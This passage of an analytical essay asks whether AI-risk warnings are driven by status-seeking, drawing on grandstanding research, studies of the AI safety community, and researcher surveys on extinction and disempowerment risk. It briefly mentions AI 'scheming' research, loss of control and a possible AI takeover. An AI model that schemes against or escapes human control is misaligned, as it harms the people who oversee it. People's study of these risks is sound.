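Biologists call a trait or action a "signal" if it conveys information about something others can't see directly. A peacock's tail takes so much energy to grow and carry that a sickly bird can't fake one. Similarly, someone who gives up a salary over a principle gives others reason to think they really believe in it. People who use "virtue signalling" as an insult usually forget that a signal can win esteem and also be honest.

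The philosophers Tosi and Warmke (2016), in *Moral Grandstanding*, offer a more exact concept. A person grandstands by contributing to a public moral discussion in order to convince others that he or she is morally respectable. The desire for recognition need not be the only motive, or even the strongest. It has to matter enough that the speaker would be disappointed to learn that nobody had been impressed. Tosi and Warmke expect grandstanding to show itself in five ways:

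- Piling on: repeating what others have already said, to register as one of the good people.
- Ramping up: making a stronger claim than the last speaker, as when one person wants a senator censured, the next wants her removed, and a third wants her prosecuted.
- Trumping up: finding a moral problem where there isn't one.
- Displaying excessive outrage or other strong emotion.
- Treating one's view as self-evident, so that anyone who doubts it must be morally deficient.

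All of these are easy to find in the days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, but sincere people do most of them too. When Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, he repeated something already said, but he also told the public that a senior colleague agreed, which people had good reason to want to know.

The psychologist Joshua Grubbs worked with both philosophers to measure the motive. *Moral grandstanding in public discourse* (Grubbs, Warmke and colleagues, 2019) reports six studies of American students, online workers and members of the public, with about 6,800 participants at the start. Questionnaires asked people why they speak up about moral and political issues. Grubbs and his colleagues distinguished two ways of seeking status, winning admiration (prestige) and shaming or silencing rivals (dominance). People who reported these motives more strongly also tended to have status-seeking personalities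 and more moral and political conflict in their daily lives.

These surveys make it likely that grandstanding exists and that some people do it more than others, but none of them was about AI. They relied on people's reports about themselves, and few people like to admit to vanity. A reader also can't use the results to tell whether a particular speech is grandstanding. Grubbs and colleagues compare grandstanding to lying, because two people can say the same false sentence when only one of them means to deceive. Warmke told the Prindle Institute that individual cases can be very difficult to identify.

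Neil Levy, another philosopher, thinks people accused of virtue signalling should often admit to it. He argues that a central and proper purpose of moral talk is to let others know which norms we are committed to, and that the number of people willing to do so is itself evidence worth considering. Fanciullo and Hill reply in *What's Wrong With Virtue Signaling?* that public discussion benefits when people signal the norms, and that advertising one's own virtue helps only to the extent that it also signals them. Levy notes that a conservative American think tank has called climate activists virtue signallers. That may be true of some of them, but it has no bearing on the temperature record.

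### What studies of the community have found

The most detailed research on safety advocates as a group is by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, who began it at Princeton in 2022. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) examine how the community forms and sustains itself through four activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They conclude that the community's overlapping groups make up one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus club, debate it online, take a job at an AI company on the advice of a careers site, and then write the posts that the next students read. Each step brings in members and produces claims about AI, which members have carried into companies, universities and governments.

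A later paper, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), draws on the study to warn of a monoculture that relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes that researchers publish their methods and data so that outsiders can challenge them.

Ahmed is a critic of the AI safety field. The publisher's description of a podcast interview with her, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, presents the community as sustaining itself by reproducing its own urgency. Her study appeared in the same special issue of the journal First Monday as the paper by Gebru and Torres. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix 2024) quotes the issue's editors, who believe that a few rich industrialists limit what computer scientists can say. Ahmed's remarks about motives are more informative because she is a critic. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, she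 says that most of the people she interviewed "are very earnest". Many seemed to want above all a place to talk about these things without stigma. Some wore effective-altruist merchandise while saying that they weren't really effective altruists and just liked the community.

That is good evidence of a wish to belong. Ahmed also sees a "self aggrandizing hero narrative" around ordinary technical work, such as marking a chatbot's output so others can recognise it. She says alignment work at Anthropic pays perhaps $400,000, and that volunteers do a lot of unpaid work and are told they will be the reason humanity gets utopia. She wants the field's leaders to explain what the world stands to lose if they are wrong, which she says they never have to do.

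Ahmed and colleagues described one community in depth, so they can't show that it is more closed or more eager for esteem than climate scientists or the researchers who study AI's present harms. Ahmed says they started with the grants of Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, which favours people inside the funded network over latecomers like Hinton. Their account of how beliefs spread through clubs, friendships and career advice also doesn't show that the beliefs are false, because true beliefs spread in the same ways.

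Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how closely connected people in AI safety are. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has spent more than $205 million on preparing for transformative AI since January 2024 and, as the article discloses, is Transformer's main funder. Researchers, their friends and their partners often work for one another's organisations. Paul Christiano, for instance, is married to a senior adviser at the foundation. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site, researchers have to win the trust of existing members, even if they already work in alignment. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in ordinary venues, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

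These habits can spread a mistake even if nobody cares about status. Transformer quotes researchers who compare work on "scheming" AI with attempts fifty years ago to teach language to apes, when hopeful scientists read too much into the animals' behaviour. They think most safety researchers act from "genuine concern", and that concerned people may naturally see rogue behaviour where there is none. They recommend stricter experiments, which would help whatever the researchers' motives.

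### Stigma as a deliberate tactic

Some safety advocates openly propose using social status to put pressure on AI developers. They argue that although nobody can take away a developer's salary or shares, campaigners can make the job shameful. One advocate proposes treating the leaders, staff and funders of companies building superintelligence as people doing evil, shunning them, and welcoming them back if they quit and speak out. This advocate thinks ordinary people will not believe in a threat to their children if those who warn of it stay friends with the people responsible.

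Other advocates object that this goes too far. Some would condemn the work without calling each worker evil, and some would exempt people who build narrow systems such as self-driving cars. An alignment researcher at OpenAI replied that comparisons with Nazi officials made him less willing to talk to the people making them, and that radicals often set their causes back.

This shows that some advocates think hard about status, but it is weak evidence that they issue warnings to gain it. Someone who really believed that a company might kill everybody would have good reason to make working there embarrassing. If such a campaign succeeds, it will also hurt the advocates' case, because AI researchers will have a social reason to say they are worried and their agreement will be weaker evidence.

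### What a motive can and cannot show

A motive can reduce the weight of someone's word without making their claim false, and simple probability shows by how much. Suppose a researcher would warn the public 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. A warning then multiplies the odds of danger by four, so a listener who thought the danger was 10% likely to be real should move to about 31%. Now suppose warnings bring so much esteem that the researcher would give one 60% of the time even without any danger. The same warning multiplies the odds by only one and a third, and the listener should move from 10% to about 13%.

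The listener's estimate never drops below 10%, because discounting a witness only removes a reason to worry and doesn't show that AI is safe. The discount also applies only to claims people take on the speaker's word, such as Hubinger's personal estimate. It doesn't apply to Hinton's argument about subgoals, which anyone can examine, or to the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened regardless of what anyone hoped to gain by mentioning it. In a close community the discount applies twice, because fifty friends who persuaded one another are not fifty independent witnesses.

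*Moral Grandstanding and the Norms of Moral Discourse* recommends answering what people say instead of guessing why they say it, except in special cases. Tosi and Warmke seem uneasy about how others use their idea of moral grandstanding. In *Moral grandstanding* (2017), they write that it shouldn't be "a cudgel to attack people who say things we dislike". In their earlier paper, they cite research on "naïve cynicism", the tendency to expect others to be more self-serving than they are.

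Sceptics can earn esteem too. *Intellectual Virtue Signaling* (Levy 2023) describes people who advertise how clever and independent they are. Levy thinks this does more harm than advertising one's morals, because it distracts from real expertise and gives contrarian opinions too much prominence. He treats it as a warning sign when someone without relevant expertise quickly offers opinions on each newly fashionable topic. That fits some of the people who began warning about AI risk in September 2026 and some of those who dismissed it the same week. A person who stays calm while others panic looks wise, and an expert who says the public has been fooled also looks brave. Ceglowski told his audience that he wanted to "vaccinate" them against an idea that fools brilliant people, which flatters those who reject it. Sceptics may also have a financial motive. A commenter on casebash's Shortform,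 a thread on an effective-altruist forum, worried about optimists whose business opportunities depend on their not changing their minds.

The status explanation is useful only if it predicts something that sincere belief doesn't. One such prediction is that people will stop giving warnings when the warnings bring no admiration. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics thought of the community as "very fringe", yet some of its members kept giving warnings for well over a decade. This counts against the idea that they wanted general prestige, but not against Ceglowski's claim, which was about esteem among enthusiasts. A small group can give its members plenty of that. Public sacrifices such as Coxon's are ambiguous for the same reason. Sacrifices made in private would be better evidence, but nobody has counted them because they go unreported.

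If the most extreme speakers win the most esteem, claims should also escalate whether or not the evidence changes, and moderates should lose their standing. Christiano, long the optimist in arguments with Yudkowsky, remained one of the most respected people in the field. His recent alarm followed very fast progress, so either status-seeking or new evidence could explain it. Weiss-Blatt herself wrote in Freethink that advocates had started to talk less about extinction and more about national security. She considered this a tactic, and it may have been, but advocates competing to sound the most outlandish would have done the opposite.

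A third prediction is that a community that rewards alarm with jobs and admiration should be hard on members who decide that the danger is small. The preference for concerned applicants fits this prediction, but a cancer charity also prefers applicants who think its cause is important. Testing the prediction would require following the careers of researchers who changed their minds in each direction. Someone could also give safety advocates and their critics the questionnaire that Grubbs and colleagues developed, and compare the scores.

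If safety advocates exaggerate their fears to gain status, they should sound more worried in public than in private. Insiders such as Coxon say their colleagues sound more worried in private. An anonymous survey is a better test than these insiders' word, because researchers can't win admiration for anonymous answers.

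## How many AI researchers are worried, and what they hold back

Researchers also risk no ridicule for sounding worried in an anonymous survey. Since 2022, four teams have collected more than 7,000 anonymous answers to questions that touch on catastrophe. Many respondents take the possibility of extinction seriously, but few call it their main worry. The figures depend heavily on how the question is worded and who chose to reply.

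### What AI authors said in 2023

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, with ties to the AI safety community. In October 2023, seven months after the release of GPT-4, the group sent a survey to everyone it could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and the group paid $50 for a reply. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 replies, from 15% of the working addresses. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version under the same title in October 2025.

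Respondents each received one of three questions, at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed only in the cause or the period:

| Cause and period in the question | Replies | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances", no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
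| "future AI advances", within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median is the middle answer, so at least half of the first group said 5% or more. The mean is about three times as high because a minority gave very large numbers. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or higher. Almost everyone also answered a separate question about how machines that outperform people at every task would affect humanity, and 38% gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. That share was 48% in a smaller survey in 2022, so the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys did not obviously make researchers more worried.

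The questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, but news reports often overstate the answers as a 5% chance of extinction. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, concedes in its *FAQ* (2025) that nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to extinction. Some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind.

### What they worry about most

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", let them answer in their own words, and sorted the replies into about 50 categories. Only 3.4% named existential risk. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) conclude that researchers see AI as a more normal technology than the public debate suggests. The team member who did most of the sorting calls the result "a clear corrective to the media hype" in Responsible AI UK's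 *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

It corrects the claim that AI researchers mostly think about extinction, but no worry came close to a majority. The most common, deliberate misuse by criminals and others, reached 10.6%. Jobs reached 7.1%, which doesn't mean that the other 93% are unconcerned about unemployment. Related fears were also split across categories. A further 4% worried mainly about alignment and control, and smaller groups named superintelligent systems, unspecified dangers or the loss of human agency. Together, these related fears come to 12% at most, and somewhat less if some answers fell into two categories.

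The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5% and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here. In the London survey, 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh or equal its risks, and 9% said the risks were greater. Those 87% could also believe there is a 5% chance of catastrophe, though that would be an alarming figure for any other technology.

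Both teams began with a point of view, and each chose the kind of question one would expect from it. AI Impacts comes out of the community that worries about extinction, while the London team includes Jack Stilgoe, one of the hype critics. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain they are. That objection is fair, but asking researchers for only their top worry hides their other worries.

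### How wording and self-selection move the figures

In the AI Impacts table, people asked how likely humanity is to be ruined by losing control of AI gave a median of 10%, while those asked about future AI advances in general gave 5%. The first figure shouldn't be higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could ruin humanity. The same two medians appeared in 2022, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a particular cause probably raised the estimates by making the disaster easier to picture.

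A 2023 experiment with college graduates, which Grace and colleagues cite, found a much larger effect. Ezra Karger and other researchers gave some participants examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to state the risk from AI in the same "1 in so many" form. Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who had given a percentage. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents said 5% when they meant almost nothing, because someone who thinks the risk is one in a million would type 0% or 1%, and many researchers gave figures well above 5%. This is a convincing argument that the respondents meant what they said, but they may not have held their opinions firmly if a few examples of rare events might have changed them.

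Self-selection can matter just as much. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the audience answered almost the same question that AI Impacts had asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median answer among 89 people was about 50% before the talk, ten times the median among AI researchers. The wording explains some of the gap, since the Harvard audience had to assume that AI companies would face little restraint, but most of it probably comes from who chooses to attend a talk with that title. In a separate survey in February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave a median of 25% for extinction or disempowerment before 2100.

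An excess of worried respondents probably did not inflate the AI Impacts figures in the same way. The vague invitation made that less likely, and 95% of the people who answered anything reached the end, so sceptics did not quit when extinction came up. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little or very little about the subject gave a median estimate of 5%, the same as everyone else.

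This defence works less well against the opposite problem, sceptics who never start the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them assumed the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Nobody knows how many of the other 85% felt as he did. If everyone who didn't reply would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 10% chance, the share giving it 10% or more would fall from 38% of respondents to about 6% of everyone invited. That is very unlikely, since most people ignore surveys because they are busy. But even 6% would be about a thousand published AI researchers, which is enough to refute the idea that only outsiders and cranks take the danger seriously, though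 not enough to show what the typical AI researcher believes.

The London survey has the same weakness to a greater degree. The team emailed 99,516 preprint authors, and 4,260 gave usable replies, about 4%. The 7.6% response rate in their paper includes everyone who started the questionnaire. The team also contacted a broader group than AI Impacts did, including scientists who apply AI in other fields, and nobody knows how much of the difference between the two results comes from that.

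All these researchers replied before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace said the results were coming soon. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, published in November 2026, asked 241 language models the extinction question and still had to compare their answers with researchers' answers from three years earlier.

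### Do people worry less because they know less?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) reports a survey by Severin Field, a researcher on a safety fellowship in Cambridge. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. He asked how well they knew certain technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

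Many respondents knew little of the safety literature. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The term refers to the idea behind Geoffrey Hinton's argument, that systems with very different goals will tend to adopt the same subgoals. People who knew such terms were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

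Field thinks much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. If he is right, safety advocates mainly need to explain themselves better. But concern could also come first, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about instrumental convergence than people who think the worry is silly.

The connection is also weak. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from Field's own fellowship, and a few very worried people who know the vocabulary could produce much of a correlation that small.

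In an experiment within Field's survey, participants read a short passage, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and a news article that didn't mention extinction, and then rated the nine statements again. Their opinions hardly changed, whichever passage they had read. If ignorance were the main obstacle, a clear explanation by Stuart Russell should have had some effect, although people can't learn much from five minutes of reading.

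Kestin and Soares saw a bigger effect after an hour. Of the 15 people in the Harvard audience who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This seems to support Field, but the newcomers had just heard a persuasive speaker among people who agreed with him, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. Before the talk, people who knew more about the subject were not significantly more worried than those who knew less.

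Both explanations are probably partly true, and ignorance doesn't seem to explain much. The AI Impacts respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave figures similar to, or only somewhat higher than, those from respondents who had hardly thought about them. Someone could settle the matter by following researchers for a few years and recording whether they started reading about safety before or after they started worrying.

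### More than two camps

Press accounts tend to divide researchers into an "AI ethics" camp that cares about current bias and exploitation and an "AI safety" camp that cares about future extinction. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, call both descriptions stereotypes. They think the two groups do differ over how likely AI is to escape control, and that many of their other disagreements follow from that. But people in both camps distrust the technology companies, want regulation and support many of the same policies, and plenty of researchers belong to neither camp.

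Field also reports two groups, people who see AI as a controllable tool and people who see it as an uncontrollable agent, but his own figures make the division less clear. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The two add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both, which is a sensible position that fits neither of his groups.

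The larger surveys contain a great many such mixtures:

- In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought that good outcomes from very capable machines were likelier than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave a chance of at least 5% to something as bad as extinction. Of the pessimists, 59% gave at least 5% to an extremely good outcome.
- When AI Impacts asked what speed of progress would make them most hopeful about the future, 35% of respondents wanted AI to go slower, 38% wanted it to go faster, and 27% chose the current speed. But 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.
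- Luye Bao and two colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, and O'Donovan and colleagues summarise the results. The largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 21% were mainly positive, and just under 10% were sceptical.

The clearest difference between worried and unworried researchers in the London survey is what they expect AI to become. About half of the respondents thought that artificial general intelligence was inevitable, and a quarter disagreed. Only 5% of those who expected it gave existential risk or alignment as their top worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Hype was the top worry for 2% of those who expected it and 10% of those who didn't. Hype critics and safety advocates also differ in what they expect AI to become.

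### Pluralistic ignorance

Surveys can reveal what researchers think in private, but researchers may not say it to one another. Coxon has claimed that executives understate their fears in public, and researchers who depend on grants, referees and colleagues have their own reasons to be careful.

One possible result is what social psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Most members of a group privately hold an opinion, but they keep quiet because each wrongly believes that the others don't share it. Their silence then seems to confirm that belief. For example, nobody may ask a question after a lecture that nobody understood, because each listener assumes the others followed it.

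In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to AI in an essay called "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". He began with an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students fill in questionnaires while smoke drifted into the room. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported it. When three students sat together, somebody reported the smoke in only 38% of the groups, because each student saw that the other two looked calm and decided that it couldn't be serious. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only one in ten reported it.

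Yudkowsky pointed out that a fire alarm is often weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. It is useful because it lets everyone know at the same time that they can leave without looking foolish. He predicted that no such signal would come for advanced AI. Respected people would say until the end that it was decades away, and anyone who acted sooner would feel embarrassed. Grace replied in 2021 that he overstated the alarm's importance, since groups often respond to growing evidence of danger without one.

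Pluralistic ignorance is hard to demonstrate because it requires measuring both what people think and what they believe others think. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) measured both among researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced today's chatbots. In May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released, 327 active NLP researchers, about 5% of the total, said whether they agreed with about 30 statements and guessed what share of their colleagues would agree.

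They sometimes badly misjudged one another's opinions, presumably because some people are much more outspoken than others. They guessed that 47% of their colleagues believed that existing techniques, given enough data and computing power, could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. They also guessed that about half wanted to make more use of neighbouring sciences such as linguistics, when 82% did.

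But the researchers guessed their colleagues' views on artificial general intelligence fairly accurately. Understanding its possible development and risks should be a priority for the field, according to 58% of them, and their guesses about how colleagues would answer were split in much the same way. They seem to have known that the subject was controversial. They underestimated their colleagues' optimism, since 89% believed the field had done the world good and the average guess was more than 15 points lower. These results don't suggest that the profession is full of people who are secretly afraid and each think they are the only one.

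The same survey did find considerable worry. Thirty-six percent of respondents thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Some who disagreed objected that nuclear war set the bar too high. Nearly a quarter of all respondents thought such a catastrophe plausible and also expected their field to have a good effect on the world.

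One result from the AI Impacts survey suggests a reason to keep quiet. AI Impacts asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% of respondents said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". They may have been thinking of the public's fear of killer robots. But a researcher who puts the risk at 10%, and knows that most colleagues blame such fears on ignorance, might well keep that estimate private.

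Pluralistic ignorance no longer seems to explain much inside the frontier companies. Samuel Marks says that more senior employees at Anthropic are generally more worried. If so, a junior employee who shares those worries has no reason to hide them, and the pressure may even be to sound worried. The more than 1,200 employees who asked Washington in July for help in planning a slowdown are also unlikely to have thought they were alone. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely because they were worried about safety, so Marks's remark may not apply to other companies. In the London survey, people who worked in industry were more likely than academics to say that the public worries too much about AI.

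### Erring on the side of least drama

Experts can also hold back without misjudging their colleagues, because sounding dramatic seems unprofessional. The best evidence comes from climate science. In 2013 the historian of science Keynyn Brysse and three colleagues compared climate scientists' earlier predictions with what had happened since. They found that the scientists had more often predicted too little change than too much, especially in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, despite sceptics' long-standing accusations of alarmism. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama".

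One of their cases was the possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which the panel found very hard to quantify. Brysse and her colleagues attributed the bias partly to values that scientists rightly admire, such as restraint, scepticism and moderation. Cautious scientists tend to lower their estimates because they would look emotional if they predicted too much disaster, but only careful if they predicted too little.

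The same might be true of AI researchers, but the evidence doesn't transfer easily. Brysse could compare forecasts with thermometer readings and satellite images, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check an estimate of 5% against. The climate panel also works by consensus among hundreds of authors, which weakens any alarming claim that some of them doubt. The AI researchers gave their estimates on an anonymous form and didn't need anyone else to agree. If fear of drama has distorted anything, it is more likely to have affected what they write in papers and tell journalists.

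In their 2020 report *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, the AI professor David Krueger and the mathematician Andrew Critch considered what such reticence could lead to. They listed impaired discussion of existential risk as a hazard in its own right, alongside reckless races between developers, the displacement of workers and people's growing dependence on machines. They reasoned that a society can't deal with a danger if the people who understand it find it awkward to mention. Open discussion is needed even if the danger is small, because it is also how people would find that out.

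Soares thinks safety advocates make the awkwardness worse. In "A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger", a June 2025 essay, he urged people who fear that AI could kill everyone, especially those who work on AI policy, to say so plainly. He argued that speakers who mention extinction apologetically teach their listeners to treat the belief as slightly shameful, and that they are more likely to get a serious answer if they present it as an obvious and serious problem. He relied mainly on his own experience of such conversations. The Harvard figures suggest that he is right about the effect on newcomers, but they don't show that plain speaking makes people better informed, since a confident speaker with a false belief might have moved the same audience just as much.

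### The fear of crying wolf

Researchers who are worried also have a respectable reason to wait before speaking out. If they warn of disaster and it doesn't come, people may not listen the next time, when the evidence is better. This happens with tornado warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms.

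AI researchers seem at least as worried about exaggeration as about extinction. In the London survey, 5.1% named hype as their greatest worry and 3.4% named existential risk. One respondent complained that people either overrate AI or treat it as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". So a researcher whose warning proves premature could lose a good deal of credibility with colleagues.

Even an accurate warning about AI is likely to look like a false alarm. Evan Hubinger estimates that humanity will probably survive the decade, and if it does, someone may mock his post warning of the danger. Researchers can avoid that ridicule by keeping quiet.

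People who argue for waiting to speak assume that better evidence will arrive in time to be useful. That is reasonable if AI advances gradually and its failures start small, as Yann LeCun expects. But if Paul Christiano is right that a takeover could come within 18 months, a researcher who protects their reputation by waiting may never get to use it. So people who disagree about the speed of progress will also disagree about when to speak, even if they are equally honest and care equally about being believed.

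Weather forecasters make thousands of forecasts, so anyone can check whether it rains on about a tenth of the days to which they give a 10% chance, and one dry day doesn't discredit them. A researcher can't build up a record like that on extinction. The closest substitute is to also make smaller predictions that can be checked, and to let people see how they turn out.

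## What past technology alarms show

People who doubt the warnings about AI often point to the record of earlier alarms about technology. The investor Sarah Guo told a conference in 2024 that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. The journalist Jason Feifer (2018), who read many old newspapers for a podcast about such fears, allowed that worries about phones and social media might turn out to be justified, but added that "the track record for technological fear-mongering is not strong".

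The argument from past alarms about new technologies is an inference from a reference class. The share of those alarms that came true serves as a first estimate for AI, so if two in a hundred came true, the estimate starts at 2%. Insurers reason this way about a new driver. It works for them because they have records of all their other drivers, including the ones who crashed, and because one 20-year-old driver is a lot like another. The same reasoning about AI requires a fair sample of past alarms and some reason to think that the alarm about AI resembles them.

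### Choosing the class

Guo's examples are a poor match for a warning of extinction. Victorian doctors speculated that the jolting of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers wanted companies to bury their overhead wires after one killed a lineman, John Feeks, in 1889. Neither group expected the end of the world, and the New Yorkers were right to worry. *The technology bucket error* (2023) objects more generally that technology is not one thing. AI could be classed with radio and television, where most of the frightening predictions now look silly. It could also be classed with asbestos, leaded petrol and tobacco, where the warnings were right, or with weapons. Each choice is defensible, and each gives a very different estimate of the danger from AI.

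On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander criticizes the argument that concern about AI is misplaced because past alarms, such as one about coffee, were false. He says one false alarm shows only that alarms are sometimes false. To support a stronger conclusion, someone would have to show that people panic over nothing more often than they ignore a real danger, and he thinks nobody has done this and perhaps nobody can. He admits that his own side, which takes AI risk seriously, makes the same mistake. For example, Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. Alexander used to find this story persuasive, but it shows only that one expert was once wrong.

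It is also hard to judge whether past alarms were right. In *The doomers were right*, algon33 goes through several that people now laugh at and finds that many described real effects. Coffee houses did help revolutionaries to organise, and machines did put textile workers out of work. algon33 thinks the benefits were larger, but that doesn't make the warnings false. People also confuse unheeded warnings with false ones. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* describes how the Luddites, skilled English workers who smashed textile machines in the 1810s, lost to a government that sent about 12,000 soldiers. But they were right about their own prospects, since wages and living standards stagnated for decades while profits grew.

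### Four collections of alarms

The best-known collection of past alarms is the Pessimists Archive, a website of newspaper clippings about old fears of new things. Marc Andreessen relied on it in his essay on AI. In an endorsement on the archive's newsletter, Andrew Ng recommended it and wondered whether it would one day include today's statements about human extinction. Its backers support it "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress". That isn't dishonest, but a collection of failed alarms can't show how often alarms fail, because it leaves out the ones that proved justified.

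The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) covers the opposite kind of case. In all 14 of its case studies, someone gave an early warning and the authorities did too little about it. In the asbestos case, a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported the harm from the dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last kind of asbestos until 1999.

The editors knew that their sample was one-sided. They asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but none of the suggestions was suitable. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* mentions the year 2000 computer bug as a candidate for later study. The agency also concedes that too much precaution costs money and reduces innovation.

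To fill the gap, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, gathered 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, retold the study for the agency's second volume in 2013. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk had not existed. Four of the 88 qualified:

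- warning labels on the sweetener saccharin
- the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976
- the long American delay in approving irradiated food
- extra planting of corn in 1971 against a blight that did far less damage than expected

Their list classes 28 of the other 84 as real risks, including acid rain, ozone loss, and lung cancer from secondhand smoke. The science was unsettled in another 32, and regulators had never acted on 11. In 7 cases, critics had looked at only one of several harms, and in the remaining 6, reducing one risk would have increased another.

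Four in 88 is less than 5%, but that doesn't establish that precaution is "nearly always beneficial", the statement PreventionWeb cites it to support. Most of the 88 cases came from a handful of books by critics of regulation, so they are a sample of complaints rather than of alarms or precautions. This makes it more impressive that about a third of the critics' examples were real dangers, since the critics were presumably looking for the most embarrassing examples they could find.

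The definition also keeps the number of false alarms low. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was wrong, and frightened parents acted on it, but Hansen and Tickner count it as an unregulated alarm rather than a false one because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, the total number of false alarms would be 15, or 17% of cases. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that many of the risks counted as real were not. He says Hansen and his colleagues sometimes treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values, and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases somewhat differently, but they are confident that there would still be few false alarms.

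Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used a fairer sample of 31 public controversies over health risks from 1948 to 1971, which Edward Lawless had listed in a 1977 book. A generation later, Mazur checked how each had turned out. Lawless had picked the cases before the science on many of them was settled, so neither man could easily bias the result. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book. Warnings that began with ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were more often true than those from officials or campaigners. Warnings that somebody had worked hard to publicise were right about as often as the others.

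| Collection | How a case got in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimists Archive | The alarm now looks foolish | Nearly all false |
| European Environment Agency (2001) | Authorities neglected a danger | All 14 real |
| Hansen and Tickner | Someone said regulators had overreacted | 28 real, 4 false, 56 neither |
| Mazur | The public argued about a health risk, 1948–1971 | 18 real, 13 false |

Nobody has compiled a full list of predicted technological catastrophes showing who made each prediction and whether they worked on the technology. Mazur's 58% is the best figure available for alarms in general, but his cases were about things like pesticides and drugs, and extinction is a much larger claim. A warning can also be right about a danger but far off about its size.

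### Six cases compared

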